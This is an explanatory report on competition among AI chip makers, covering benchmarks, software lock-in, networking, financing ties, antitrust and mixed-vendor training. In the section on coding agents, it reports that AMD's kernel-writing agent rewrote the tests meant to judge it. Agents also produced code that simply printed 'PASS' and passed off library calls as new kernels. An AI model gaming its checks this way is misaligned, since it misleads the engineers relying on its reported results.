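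Results from MLPerf, a set of standard tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, are similar. In the September 2026 inference round, a cluster of 512 AMD MI355Xs had the highest throughput on DeepSeek R1, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 entries used up to 288 GPUs, so AMD's lead came at least partly from using more chips. The GB300 led on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B, and AMD beat the GB200 on Llama 2 70B. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system, with 72 GPUs, was 95 percent faster than the GB300.

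### Vera Rubin's training results

MLPerf's training tests measure how long a system takes to bring a model to a set level of quality, as MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains. The November 2026 round was the first with Vera Rubin. NVIDIA (2026) gives these gains per GPU over its own GB300 racks:

| Test | GPUs | Gain over GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | 1,024 | 2× |
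| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4× |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6× |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 72 | 1.5× |
| DLRMv4, recommendations | 128 | 1.4× |

One architecture improved on its predecessor in tests of language models, image generation and recommendation systems, which supports the idea of an all-purpose chip. The reinforcement-learning test combines training and inference, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them.

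Vera Rubin had the fastest time in six of the seven tests, and a cluster of 10,240 GB300s was fastest in the seventh, DeepSeek-V3. But companies choose which tests to enter, and every rival platform skipped at least one. Google (2026) published ten results from the round, some on its Ironwood TPUs and some on Nvidia's GPUs. About 80 percent of the entries in the main division, where everyone has to train the same model, ran on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's seven wins are therefore weaker evidence of its chips' advantage than they would be if Google and AMD had entered every test.

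The tests are also short. Vera Rubin finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in 4.14 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, which is about 71 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used around 2.8 million GPU-hours on weaker chips to train the real model. A four-minute test can't reveal the kind of hardware failures that held back the GB200 in 2025. The results also leave out prices. By the same break-even rule, Vera Rubin is a better buy for these training jobs only if its total cost is less than 1.4 to 2 times the GB300's, depending on the job.

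Nvidia's headline figure for inference is much larger. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of more than ten times over the previous generation in AI agent output per watt. This figure comes from a new MLPerf test, Endpoints, and isn't directly comparable with the training gains, which are per GPU. In the September inference round, Vera Rubin was slightly less than twice as fast as the GB300, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the choice of test and measure.

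### Where the two jobs pull apart

The two phases of inference need different things from a chip. On the H100 with the 70-billion-weight model, a prompt of 2,000 tokens has an arithmetic intensity of about 4,000 operations per byte, and the chip could in theory process it in 0.14 seconds. Generating a 500-token answer for the same user would then take more than ten seconds, nearly all of it spent reading memory. The chip could process the prompt just as fast with a sixth of its memory bandwidth, and generate the answer just as fast with a small fraction of its arithmetic units.

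When the same GPUs process prompts and generate answers, new prompts keep interrupting the answers in progress. Large services therefore often use one group of chips for prompts and another for answers, a technique called disaggregated serving. Patel and colleagues say that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading developers use it. In their tests, it raised throughput per GPU at almost every response speed on Nvidia's chips, but on AMD's MI355X it helped only with large batches and slow responses. Nvidia reports a gain of nearly 50 percent per GPU on Llama 3.1 405B, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*. Nvidia compared a GB200 rack using the technique with a B200 server that didn't, so some of the gain may come from the rack.

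Once the two phases run on separate machines, an operator has less reason to use the same chip for both. It could buy chips with plenty of arithmetic and cheaper memory for prompts, and chips with very fast memory for answers. But the right ratio of one to the other depends on the work. Summarising long documents involves a lot of reading and little writing, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in reply to a short question. An operator with identical GPUs can move them between the two groups as demand shifts, but one with specialised chips may find half of them idle.

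Low-latency serving is a harder case for GPUs. Some customers will pay for very fast answers, such as for live speech or when a programmer is waiting for an AI agent to finish. To give one user 1,000 tokens a second from the 70-billion-weight model, a system has to read 70 terabytes a second. That takes the full memory bandwidth of 21 H100s, even if splitting the work among them adds no overhead. Cerebras and Groq designed chips that keep the weights in memory on the processor itself, which is far faster than HBM but holds much less. Groq's first chip had only 230 megabytes, so the same model would need more than 300 of them. This approach works well for serving a few users quickly but is expensive for serving many.

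Software may help GPUs close some of this gap. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* examined whether TileRT, a program for running models on Nvidia GPUs one request at a time, could compete with Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. TileRT, too, uses separate engines for prompts and answers.

The leading chip designers have started to act on these differences. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's inference technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. Google now sells its eighth-generation TPU in two versions, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Google's first TPU, in 2015, could only do inference, but the amount of inference has grown since then. Designing a chip costs about the same however many the company makes, so a separate inference chip makes more sense when the company expects to sell or use a great many.

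### How much of the 2023 claim is left

The H100 is no longer the best GPU for "basically all" uses, and it is far from the best for serving the largest models. The reasoning behind that claim has held up better, because training and high-volume inference still overlap enough that Nvidia and AMD each sell one architecture for both. Buyers can also train a model on a cluster and then serve it on the same hardware, an advantage that benchmarks don't measure.

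However, more inference now falls outside the "high-volume" category than in 2023. With long contexts, arithmetic units wait for data even when batches are large, and customers who pay for speed force operators to use small batches. Both conditions are common in work with AI agents. If that work keeps growing, general-purpose GPUs will still be able to do every job but will be the cheapest choice for fewer of them. Nvidia's deal with Groq suggests that Nvidia expects this too.

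## What keeps buyers with Nvidia?

By the summer of 2026, AMD's MI355X could serve some models for about the same cost per token as Nvidia's GB300. Yet AMD sells far fewer chips. In the last quarter of 2025, it shipped about one-thirteenth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Timing explains part of the gap, because AMD's good results are recent and large buyers order well in advance. People in the industry usually attribute the rest to CUDA, but Nvidia's networking equipment, its financial support for customers and its control over scarce chips could also discourage buyers from leaving.

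### From a PyTorch program down to the chip

Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework for the Python language. A PyTorch program contains instructions such as "multiply these two matrices" and leaves out how the chip should do it. PyTorch passes each operation to a library, which picks a kernel, a small and heavily tuned program that carries out one operation on one kind of accelerator. Jobs that use several chips also need a communication library to move data between them. Each vendor has its own version of these layers:

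| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, PyTorch | PyTorch, JAX |
| Standard operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN | hipBLASLt, MIOpen, AITER | XLA compiler | Neuron compiler |
| Custom kernels | CUDA, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas | NKI |
| Communication | NCCL | RCCL, MoRI | part of XLA | Neuron's own library |

At the top layer, moving to AMD takes little work. AMD's version of PyTorch accepts "cuda" as the device name, so many programs run unchanged. Programs need more adaptation to run on TPUs and Trainium, because the compilers for those chips schedule the computation in advance and work best when matrix sizes stay the same from one step to the next.

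Most of the work of switching to another chip is in the kernels. A developer who needs only standard operations can use the vendor's kernels, but frontier developers write many of their own and tune them to details of the chip. For example, Nvidia's GPUs run threads (parallel strands of a program) in groups of 32, while AMD's GPUs up to the MI355X use groups of 64. AMD's HIP language is close enough to CUDA that tools can translate much of the code automatically, but a kernel designed around groups of 32 may still run slowly after translation.

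AMD faces a similar problem with its own chips. Its newest GPU, the MI455X, switches to groups of 32 and has a new instruction set, so AMD's engineers have to rewrite kernels too. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, checked how far ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, and the programs that depend on it supported the chip in July:

| Layer | Support for the MI455X in July 2026 |
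|---|---|
| PyTorch | Code accepted, but inactive until AMD released a newer ROCm; no automated tests on the chip |
| Kernels | More than a hundred proposed changes since spring, about a quarter of them closed without being accepted |
| Communication | No working way to spread a model's experts over many chips |
| Inference programs | One had a version for the chip but no tests; another ran four models, partly on a simulator |

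Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, has nearly the same instruction set as Blackwell, so a customer who stays with Nvidia can reuse more of its work.

### Rewriting code and checking it

Code that runs on a new chip can still give wrong answers. Shan and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1 on AMD's GPUs with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored above 95 percent when one group of chips processed the prompts and another generated the answers. When engineers added a common technique for dividing up the attention calculation, the score fell to nearly zero. AMD fixed the fault in March 2026.

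Another fault made the model write fluent but wrong answers. Engineers traced it to a kernel that used a block of memory without clearing it first, and fixed it in June. In July, accuracy still dropped from about 94 percent to about 80 percent when the system handled exactly 64 requests at once. Speed tests alone would not have caught any of these faults.

Training is harder to check, because a small numerical error can build up over weeks and show up only as a slightly worse model. *Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing*, an essay that compares Nvidia with Intel in the 1990s, says a developer using different chips has to retest numerical stability, whether the model learns as it should, speed, and how well the job spreads over many machines. The essay estimates that this would take hundreds of millions of dollars and several years of engineering for a frontier model. These figures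 are rough, and developers that already use several kinds of chip may have spent less.

Even if they are right, the cost is mostly fixed, so it matters much less to a large customer. Suppose moving costs $300 million and the new chips are 20 percent cheaper to use. A company would recover the money after moving $1.5 billion of computing. At its 2025 rate of cloud spending, Anthropic could do that in less than three months. A startup that spends $10 million a year on computing would save only $2 million of it. If its move cost $5 million, it would need two and a half years to break even, and its new chips would be out of date by then.

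Google and Anthropic train on other chips, and OpenAI is preparing to use TPUs. Customers with smaller budgets and custom kernels written for Nvidia GPUs have little reason to follow.

### Inference programs that run on several vendors' chips

A small company that only wants to serve an existing open model is in a better position, because most of the software it needs has already been written. It can use vLLM or SGLang, open-source programs that batch requests and run models on either Nvidia's or AMD's GPUs. Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a Korean startup that makes inference chips, even says that CUDA "is no longer a factor" in inference.

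Choy has a commercial interest in selling chips, but the evidence on single-server performance partly supports him. AMD support became part of vLLM's stable releases in January 2026, and vLLM's developers have since reported throughput gains of 1.2 to 4.4 times on AMD's chips. On MiniMax M3, a recent open model, AMD's MI355X has caught up with Nvidia's B200, but only when running AMD's own inference software.

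Large services are harder to move because they combine several techniques across many servers, and combining them was AMD's weak point in the February benchmarks. Shan and colleagues found that some combinations now work for DeepSeek-V4, but developers had to exclude one for the Kimi model after a memory fault. Operators therefore have to test each new model and arrangement of machines.

Automated tests would catch more of these problems. The most useful ones block a software change until it passes. AMD wanted vLLM to have at least 90 percent as many of these blocking tests for its chips as for Nvidia's by its July conference. It missed the target after managers moved GPUs away from the team responsible. An important open-source project had no nightly tests for clusters that use AMD's network cards and Kubernetes, the standard program for managing groups of servers.

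### Can coding agents remove the software barrier?

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, could make much of this work cheaper. Jeremy Nixon, a former Google researcher who founded the startup Infinity, says his team used agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about 10 hours. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* reports that Nixon presented this as proof that rivals are overcoming one of Nvidia's biggest advantages. DeepSeek's founder has said that coding agents and the company's own programming language made AI software much easier to build.

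Bing Xu, who sold his last chip-software startup to Nvidia, replies that agents can produce a lot of code quickly but "verification is the biggest bottleneck". Chris Lattner, whose company Modular sells software that runs on several vendors' chips, calls the excitement "very overblown". He thinks writing code is a small part of the job and tuning it for real use is the hard part. Agents also have few public examples to learn from, because chip software is a niche field.

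Both sides could be right, since Nixon's ten hours were spent producing the software, while Xu and Lattner are discussing how to make such software fast and reliable. Lattner also has a commercial reason for his doubts, because Modular would have less to sell if agents made this work easy.

Agents can do some of the tuning for AMD's chips as well. AMD's GEAK agent writes and improves kernels, and one of its rewrites made a model run 21.8 percent faster on the MI355X, measured over the whole system. On another important operation, its improvements levelled off at about 10 percent. Two or three engineers at SemiAnalysis used agents to get new models running on release day and to fix faults in vLLM. Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software working on AMD hardware.

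Checking the agents' work also took a lot of engineering, because the agents cheated. AMD's engineers had to stop GEAK from rewriting the tests meant to judge its kernels. They built a detector for code that simply printed "PASS", and banned agents from calling a ready-made library and presenting the result as a new kernel. These are examples of Xu's bottleneck, although the engineers automated some of the checks.

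Agents also need GPUs to test their code on. One engineer may run dozens of agents at once, and AMD is short of GPUs. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD's engineers have less than a tenth of the stable GPU capacity that Nvidia's have, even counting about 8,000 GPUs due to arrive in 2026. Nvidia can therefore run more agents, and says it already uses them to develop CUDA faster.

However, a customer could still move to AMD once AMD's software is good enough for its own work, even if Nvidia's keeps improving and remains better. AMD also publishes its compiler and most of its kernels, so agents can read and change them.

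SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, but by July 2026 it saw a "great chance of success" if AMD solved two problems: the shortage of test machines and the difficulty of producing Helios, the rack in which AMD sells the MI455X. Much of that difficulty is in the networking.

### Networking

In an AI cluster, a scale-up network joins the accelerators inside a server or rack, and a slower scale-out network connects the racks. Nvidia's scale-up technology is NVLink. For scale-out, it sells InfiniBand, which it acquired with the networking company Mellanox in 2020, and a version of Ethernet, the standard in most data centres.

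NVLink gave buyers a strong reason to choose Nvidia for large mixture-of-experts models. Nvidia was selling racks of 72 linked GPUs while AMD's chips still came in groups of eight. Helios, AMD's first competing system, also links 72 GPUs. Each one can send 1.8 terabytes a second to the others, the same as Nvidia's figure for Vera Rubin.

However, AMD needs more parts to reach that speed. It buys its scale-up switches from Broadcom, the only company shipping a suitable model. The switches aren't designed for 72 GPUs, and about a sixth of their capacity is unused. AMD's signals also weaken in the copper cables, so about 85 percent of the links in Meta's version of the rack need an extra chip to restore the signal. The design relies on the kind of internal cables that made Nvidia's GB200 hard to manufacture. Nvidia removed those cables from Vera Rubin, but too late for AMD to do the same.

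Google and Amazon have long had their own scale-up networks. Google links each TPU directly to its neighbours, with up to 9,216 TPUs in an Ironwood pod, and Amazon connects its Trainium chips with NeuronLink. Customers of either company therefore have little reason to prefer Nvidia for its networking.

The scale-out network is a weaker reason to stay with Nvidia. Many companies sell Ethernet equipment, and AMD's new network card deals with the main problem of AI traffic: a few very large flows crowd onto the same links. The card spreads each flow's packets over many paths, avoiding busy ones, and puts the data back in order at the other end. Shan and colleagues judge that this solves the same problem as Nvidia's combination of network cards and switches. AMD's version follows an open standard, so customers can buy the switches from other vendors.

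### Scarce chips, credit and rebates

In a shortage, the seller decides which customers wait. When the analyst Nick Patience asked Huang about Europe's energy problems in October 2026, Huang said that Nvidia can send chips elsewhere if a site is delayed, because it has one standard architecture. This keeps chips from sitting unused, but it also makes a customer's place in the queue depend on Nvidia's goodwill. A cloud company might buy fewer AMD chips than it would like for fear of losing that place, even if Nvidia never makes a threat.

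Nvidia also invests in its customers. In November 2025, Huang defended billions of dollars of these investments by saying it was important that Nvidia's chips run all the top AI models, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

OpenAI is the largest example. Nvidia has invested tens of billions of dollars in it, and in August 2026 agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data-centre project in Ohio that will use only Nvidia chips. Huang wrote that OpenAI had committed to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia servers by 2030.

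Despite these ties, OpenAI was planning to buy TPUs two months after the guarantee, and was advertising for an engineer to lead the work of adapting its best models to them. It had already begun renting TPUs from Google in 2025. According to Parekh, OpenAI then reached a new deal with Nvidia, and afterwards said it had no current plans to use TPUs. OpenAI may have used TPUs partly to get better terms from Nvidia, but forming a specialised team suggests that it intends to run real work on them this time.

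Neoclouds have fewer alternatives because they need to borrow heavily. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for these companies. The sum is about one and a half times Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, but much of this kind of support is promises that cost Nvidia money only if a cloud company gets into trouble.

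A loan guarantee from Nvidia can save a buyer as much as a discount would. Suppose a cloud company borrows $1 billion to buy servers and repays it evenly over four years, owing about $500 million on average. If the guarantee lowers the interest rate by four percentage points, the company saves about $80 million over the four years, or 8 percent of the price of the servers. A rival without the money to back such a loan would have to cut its prices by about that much to match the offer.

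In July 2026, Nvidia went further with the AI Compute Partnership. It promised to rent any capacity that a participating cloud company couldn't sell, in return for a share of the revenue from the chips it had sold that company. Nvidia told some clouds that they could rent only to customers it approved, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026), which draws on reports by The Wall Street Journal and Reuters. Some cloud companies objected that they should choose their own customers, and some Nvidia employees worried about attracting antitrust investigations.

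The Journal reported in August that Nvidia had paused some of the deals. Nvidia disputes this and says the business model is still in place and evolving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. Nvidia reportedly preferred clouds to divide their capacity among several smaller AI companies instead of renting it all to one large buyer. That would help startups find computing power and start more of them on Nvidia's chips.

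AMD also offers incentives, using its own shares. Under a deal from October 2025, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. It receives them in stages as it buys more chips and as AMD's share price rises, and the last stage requires a share price of $600. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion. SemiAnalysis calculates that this is close to 105 percent of what OpenAI will pay for the chips, and says Meta has similar terms. If the share price stays below $600, OpenAI gets fewer shares and each is worth less. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because they end up owning a smaller part of the company.

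The size of the rebate suggests that a good price per token was not enough to win OpenAI's order. But the rebate is an imperfect measure of how strongly CUDA keeps customers with Nvidia, because AMD was also asking OpenAI to commit to a rack AMD had never built, and OpenAI is large enough to demand exceptional terms from any supplier. Problems with AMD's own chips had also put off large buyers before. Microsoft bought the MI300X in 2023, then skipped AMD's next two chips because of unreliable memory and poor software. It now plans to use the MI455X.

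### Huang's resignation and return

Huang had personally arranged many of these ties, so his resignation on 12 November 2026 raised the question of whether customers' loyalty depended on him. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns*, Franzen (2026) asked how much of America's AI expansion relied on investors' belief in Huang as a dealmaker. Wall Street analysts expected his departure to hurt Nvidia, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's exit rocks Nvidia and creates openings for rival companies* (2026). Patience expected very little to change for customers in the short term, because demand for Nvidia's systems didn't depend on who was chief executive and the company had planned its products years ahead.

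There is little evidence of how customers responded to Huang's resignation. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that smaller rivals had already begun to win customers before he left, and predicted that his departure would reinforce the trend. His resignation can't have caused OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs or Oracle's decision to offer them, because both date from October, before he resigned.

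Nvidia announced that its board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Huang. Days earlier, its chair had said the board did not intend to bring him back, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. Colette Kress, the finance chief, had run the company for eleven days. Large customers take far longer than that to choose and install a new kind of chip, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would respond to a permanent change of leadership.

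### What competition authorities have alleged

Dominating a market is legal in the United States and the European Union. Competition authorities have to show that a company gained or used its position unlawfully, for example by punishing customers who also buy from rivals.

France has investigated Nvidia the longest. Officials searched the company's French offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing, and the competition authority later opened a separate case on Nvidia. The authority's 2024 study of generative AI warned that the industry's dependence on CUDA was a risk to competition, which is not a finding that Nvidia broke the law. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Umberto Berkani, who heads the authority's investigations, said in July 2026 that the Nvidia investigation was "nearing the end" but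 gave no date for a ruling.

Press reports in 2024 said that the US Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who didn't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia said that it "wins on merit", that customers can choose whatever suits them best, and that it had not received a subpoena. The department had not brought a competition case against the company by the end of 2025.

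In December 2024 the European Commission approved, without conditions, Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides GPUs among different jobs. The decision covered only the effects of the purchase and did not clear Nvidia's wider conduct. The Commission had reportedly also asked Nvidia's customers and rivals whether the company tied its products together, but such questions are preliminary and don't amount to a formal accusation.

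China's market regulator has made the most serious allegation. When it approved the Mellanox purchase in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and not to force them to buy GPUs and networking equipment together. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken these conditions and China's antimonopoly law, and said it would investigate further. Nvidia says it complies with the law in all respects. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, whose export rules prevented Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so the case is hard to separate from the dispute between the two governments.

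Much of Nvidia's lead can be explained without misconduct. Nvidia spent nearly two decades building CUDA, and it had a working rack of 72 GPUs well before AMD. AMD's untested software and shortage of test machines result from its own decisions. Nvidia has also become more cooperative in at least one case. In 2025 it refused to help AMD adapt to changes in its communication software. A year later, it agreed to accept AMD's code into NIXL, the open-source library that moves stored context between chips, and it added the first part in June 2026.

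Nvidia's conduct is a more plausible reason that buyers stay when it controls something they can't get elsewhere. A rule that clouds may rent only to approved customers restricts their business, unlike a faster chip. Nvidia's use of credit is harder to judge, since AMD also rewards customers with rebates for buying more of its chips. Competition authorities usually treat such offers more strictly when they come from a dominant company, because a small rival may be unable to match them. The best evidence of unlawful conduct would be records showing that Nvidia delayed deliveries or withdrew credit after a customer bought other chips. Investigators can demand such records, but outsiders can only watch how Nvidia treats customers such as OpenAI once they receive their TPUs.

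## Why does a training run want identical chips?

A developer that buys TPUs or AMD GPUs alongside its Nvidia GPUs must decide which jobs to run on each. Splitting one training run across them is the hardest option, because in synchronous training every chip has to wait for the slowest.

### One step of training

*TANGRAM* (Tao, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes a training step as having three parts. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the model's layers in order. The last layer predicts the next tokens, and the chips calculate the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers to find the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Finally, the chips use the gradients to adjust the weights, and the next step starts from the new weights.

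A frontier model is far too big for one chip, so engineers divide the work of training it in several ways. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and a different part of the batch. At the end of each training step, the groups average their gradients so that every copy makes the same adjustment. No group can start the next step until every group has finished.

Tensor parallelism, which is also used in large-scale inference, splits each layer across chips by giving each chip a slice of every matrix. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, count two exchanges of partial results per layer in the forward pass alone. In an 80-layer model, one slow chip can therefore hold up the chips that share its layers at 160 points in each forward pass.

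Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips several consecutive layers. Engineers split the batch into smaller pieces called micro-batches, so the first group can start on the second piece while the second group works on the first. Groups exchange only the results at the boundaries between them, so this method needs much less communication than the others.

Large runs usually combine all three. Tensor parallelism normally runs between chips with very fast links, while pipeline parallelism can run over a slower network, so the boundary between two groups of layers is the easiest place to switch from one kind of chip to another.

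### The slowest chip sets the pace

Suppose that a model has 32 layers and that two groups with the same number of chips share them. The second group's chips run at 0.8 of the speed of the first group's. If the fast group needs one unit of time to put a micro-batch through a layer, the slow group needs 1.25. With fast chips in both groups and 16 layers in each, one micro-batch would come off the line every 16 units. The mixed groups do worse:

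| Layers on fast / slow chips | Time, fast group | Time, slow group | Throughput compared with all-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 16 | 16 | 20 | 80% |
| 17 / 15 | 17 | 18.75 | 85% |
| 18 / 14 | 18 | 17.5 | 89% |
| 19 / 13 | 19 | 16.25 | 84% |

Whichever group takes longer sets the rate. With an even split, the fast chips are idle for a fifth of the time, and the whole system runs as if every chip were slow. Moving two layers to the fast group recovers most of the lost speed. Perfect balance would put 17.8 layers there and give 90 percent, the average of the two speeds, but engineers normally move whole layers. They also have to allow for extra work at the ends of the model, such as calculating the loss.

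The same reasoning applies to data parallelism, where slower chips can take a smaller part of the batch. But this only works if someone knows which chips are slow. In an evenly divided run on 16,384 chips, a single chip at 0.8 of normal speed could cut throughput by up to a fifth, while removing its entire server of eight chips would reduce it by 0.05 percent.

Training on a mixed cluster is sometimes faster when the weaker chips are left idle. Tao and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 7.1 billion weights on a cluster of Nvidia V100s and much weaker T4s. Each training step took 12.2 seconds with a planning program that used every GPU, and 5.8 seconds with their own program, Tangram, which left the T4s idle.

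### What balancing doesn't fix

When a model is split between different chips to balance their speed, a chip's share may not fit in its memory. In *MemX*, Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) divided a 32-layer Llama 2 model between chips from two vendors, called X and Y. Dividing the layers by speed put 21 of them on X's chips, which ran out of memory. Dividing them by memory put only 8 on X's chips, and the mixed system reached 55 trillion operations a second, less than X's chips alone (70 trillion) or Y's alone (86 trillion).

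Meng and colleagues treat the 55 as a total for both chips, but it is probably an average per chip, which would mean that mixing wasted about 30 percent of their combined speed rather than 65 percent. Based on the paper's own timings, if Y's chips are always busy and X's are busy 41 percent of the time, the total is about 115, or 57 per chip. The 21/11 split also implies that X's chips are faster, which the separate speeds contradict. The example is good evidence that memory can spoil a balanced split, but weaker evidence of how much speed this wastes.

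Mixing GPU types also makes it harder to choose a plan. Tao and colleagues calculate that, for a 40-layer model on 512 GPUs, adding a second type multiplies the number of possible plans by about ten trillion. Their program doesn't have to examine them all. Its planning time for a small cluster rose from 31 seconds with one type of GPU to about 16 minutes with four, which is still short compared with a training run that lasts weeks.

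Communication is a bigger obstacle. Nvidia's and AMD's communication libraries, NCCL and RCCL, accept similar commands, but each works only with its own vendor's hardware. General-purpose libraries such as Gloo can connect the two vendors' chips, but this is slow because they copy data from one accelerator into the server's ordinary memory, send it over the network, and copy it onto the other accelerator.

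*HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that avoids these copies. The server's processor still manages each transfer, but the data goes straight from the accelerator's memory to the network card. The library achieved 17 to 19 times Gloo's bandwidth between different vendors' chips. But when adding up gradients across all the chips, which data parallelism needs at every step, it reached at most 71 percent of the bandwidth that the slower vendor's own library achieved on that vendor's chips.

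Even when the chips can exchange data, they don't calculate exactly the same results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different vendors' kernels add numbers in different orders, and a training run performs an enormous number of additions.

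Tang and colleagues measured the effect by training a model with 20 billion weights on four kinds of chip for 300 steps each. On average, the loss differed from an Nvidia A100's by between 0.4 and 1.2 percent, within their limit of 1.5 percent. Differences this small may be harmless, but they make faults harder to find. An engineer who gets different results from two chips has to work out whether the cause is rounding or a broken kernel, and 300 steps is too short a test to rule out an error that builds up slowly.

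### Failures and spares

Large runs also need spare machines because hardware fails often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It still kept the run doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time, mainly by automating restarts.

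If all the chips ran throughout, there was one interruption for every 5.8 years of a single chip's operation. Individual chips were fairly reliable, but synchronous training stops all of them when one fails.

A cluster with two kinds of chip needs two sets of spares, because an AMD server can't simply take over the work of an Nvidia one. Suppose each of Meta's interruptions had put a server out of use for half a day, so that about four servers were out at any time. If failures were random and independent, nine spares would be enough 99 percent of the time. If the same number of servers were split equally between two vendors, the operator would need six spares of each kind, or twelve in all.

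Three extra servers hardly matter in a cluster of 2,048. The cost is proportionally larger for a small cloud company, or for one with five kinds of chip. This is probably the least serious obstacle to mixing chips in a frontier run.

### Experiments with mixed chips

In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) connected a server of eight Nvidia H200s to one of eight AMD MI325Xs. They trained Llama 8B and Qwen2 7B for 500 steps, splitting each model's layers between the two vendors' GPUs. Throughput was 98.2 percent of the Nvidia-only baseline for Llama and 94.4 percent for Qwen2.

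These are almost certainly per-GPU figures. The baseline used eight GPUs and the mixed system sixteen, so if the percentages referred to total throughput, adding eight AMD GPUs would have slowed training. As per-GPU figures, they mean the two servers together did nearly twice the work of the Nvidia server alone.

Wang and colleagues compared two 16-chip systems, one made of two Nvidia A800 servers and the other of one A800 server and one server of another vendor's chips. The mixed system took 7.6 percent longer per step, so its throughput was 93 percent of the uniform system's.

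The average-speed rule from the 32-layer example gives a ceiling for each of these tests:

| Test | Other vendor's chips alone (Nvidia = 100%) | Ceiling for the mixture | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Llama 8B | 97% | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen2 7B | 92% | 96% | 94.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 95% | 97.6% | 93% |

All three came within five percentage points of their ceilings, so the software lost little at this size. But the two kinds of chip were nearly equally fast in each test, so the results don't show how well balancing works when one chip is twice as fast as the other.

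The percentages also don't reflect how hard the engineering was. Hu and colleagues report that training frequently hung during development, even though the two vendors' libraries have similar commands.

Tao and colleagues tested a larger difference in speed, but only between generations of Nvidia GPU. Four A100s took 32 seconds per step on a GPT-3-style model with 13 billion weights. Adding eight V100s reduced this to 20 seconds. Throughput therefore rose by 60 percent, while the chips' rated speeds would allow a rise of about 80 percent. Adding four more V100s, with less memory and slower links, saved no further time.

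The best-known numbers from these papers don't measure how a mixed cluster compares with a uniform one. Tangram's gain of up to 2.3 times is over other programs for planning work on mixed clusters, and HetCCL's 16.9 percent gain is over sending the data through ordinary memory. MemX's main experiment, on 20 GPUs from three vendors, tested how accurately the program could predict the length of a step. The predictions were off by an average of 12 percent, and the results for 40 and 60 GPUs are simulations.

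In the largest experiment, Tang and colleagues trained a model with 100 billion weights on 1,024 chips of four kinds and report up to 16 percent better performance than uniform clusters. That is more than the average-speed rule allows, but the rule assumes that a chip's speed doesn't depend on which part of the job it gets. One of their chips had 96 gigabytes of memory and modest arithmetic speed, and another had a third of the memory and nearly three times the speed. The first groups in a pipeline must store more intermediate results than the later ones, so giving them the chips with the most memory could make every chip more productive.

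### How much the small tests can show

These experiments show that chips from different vendors can train one model together. In Hu and colleagues' test, the loss curve was nearly the same as on uniform hardware.

They provide much less evidence about reliability. At the per-chip rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, a system of 16 chips would have one about every 130 days, so a test of 500 steps would probably finish without one. A cluster of 1,024 chips would have one every two days. A frontier run has to recover from failures many times a day, and using two vendors' software adds more ways for a recovery to go wrong.

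It is also uncertain how well mixed systems scale. Wang and colleagues' mixed system of 32 chips did 56 percent more work than 16 A800s, and doubling it to 64 chips added at most another 51 percent. Throughput per chip was therefore 78 percent of the A800 baseline at 32 chips and about 59 percent at 64. They didn't test uniform clusters of those sizes, which would also have lost some efficiency, so it isn't clear how much of the decline came from mixing.

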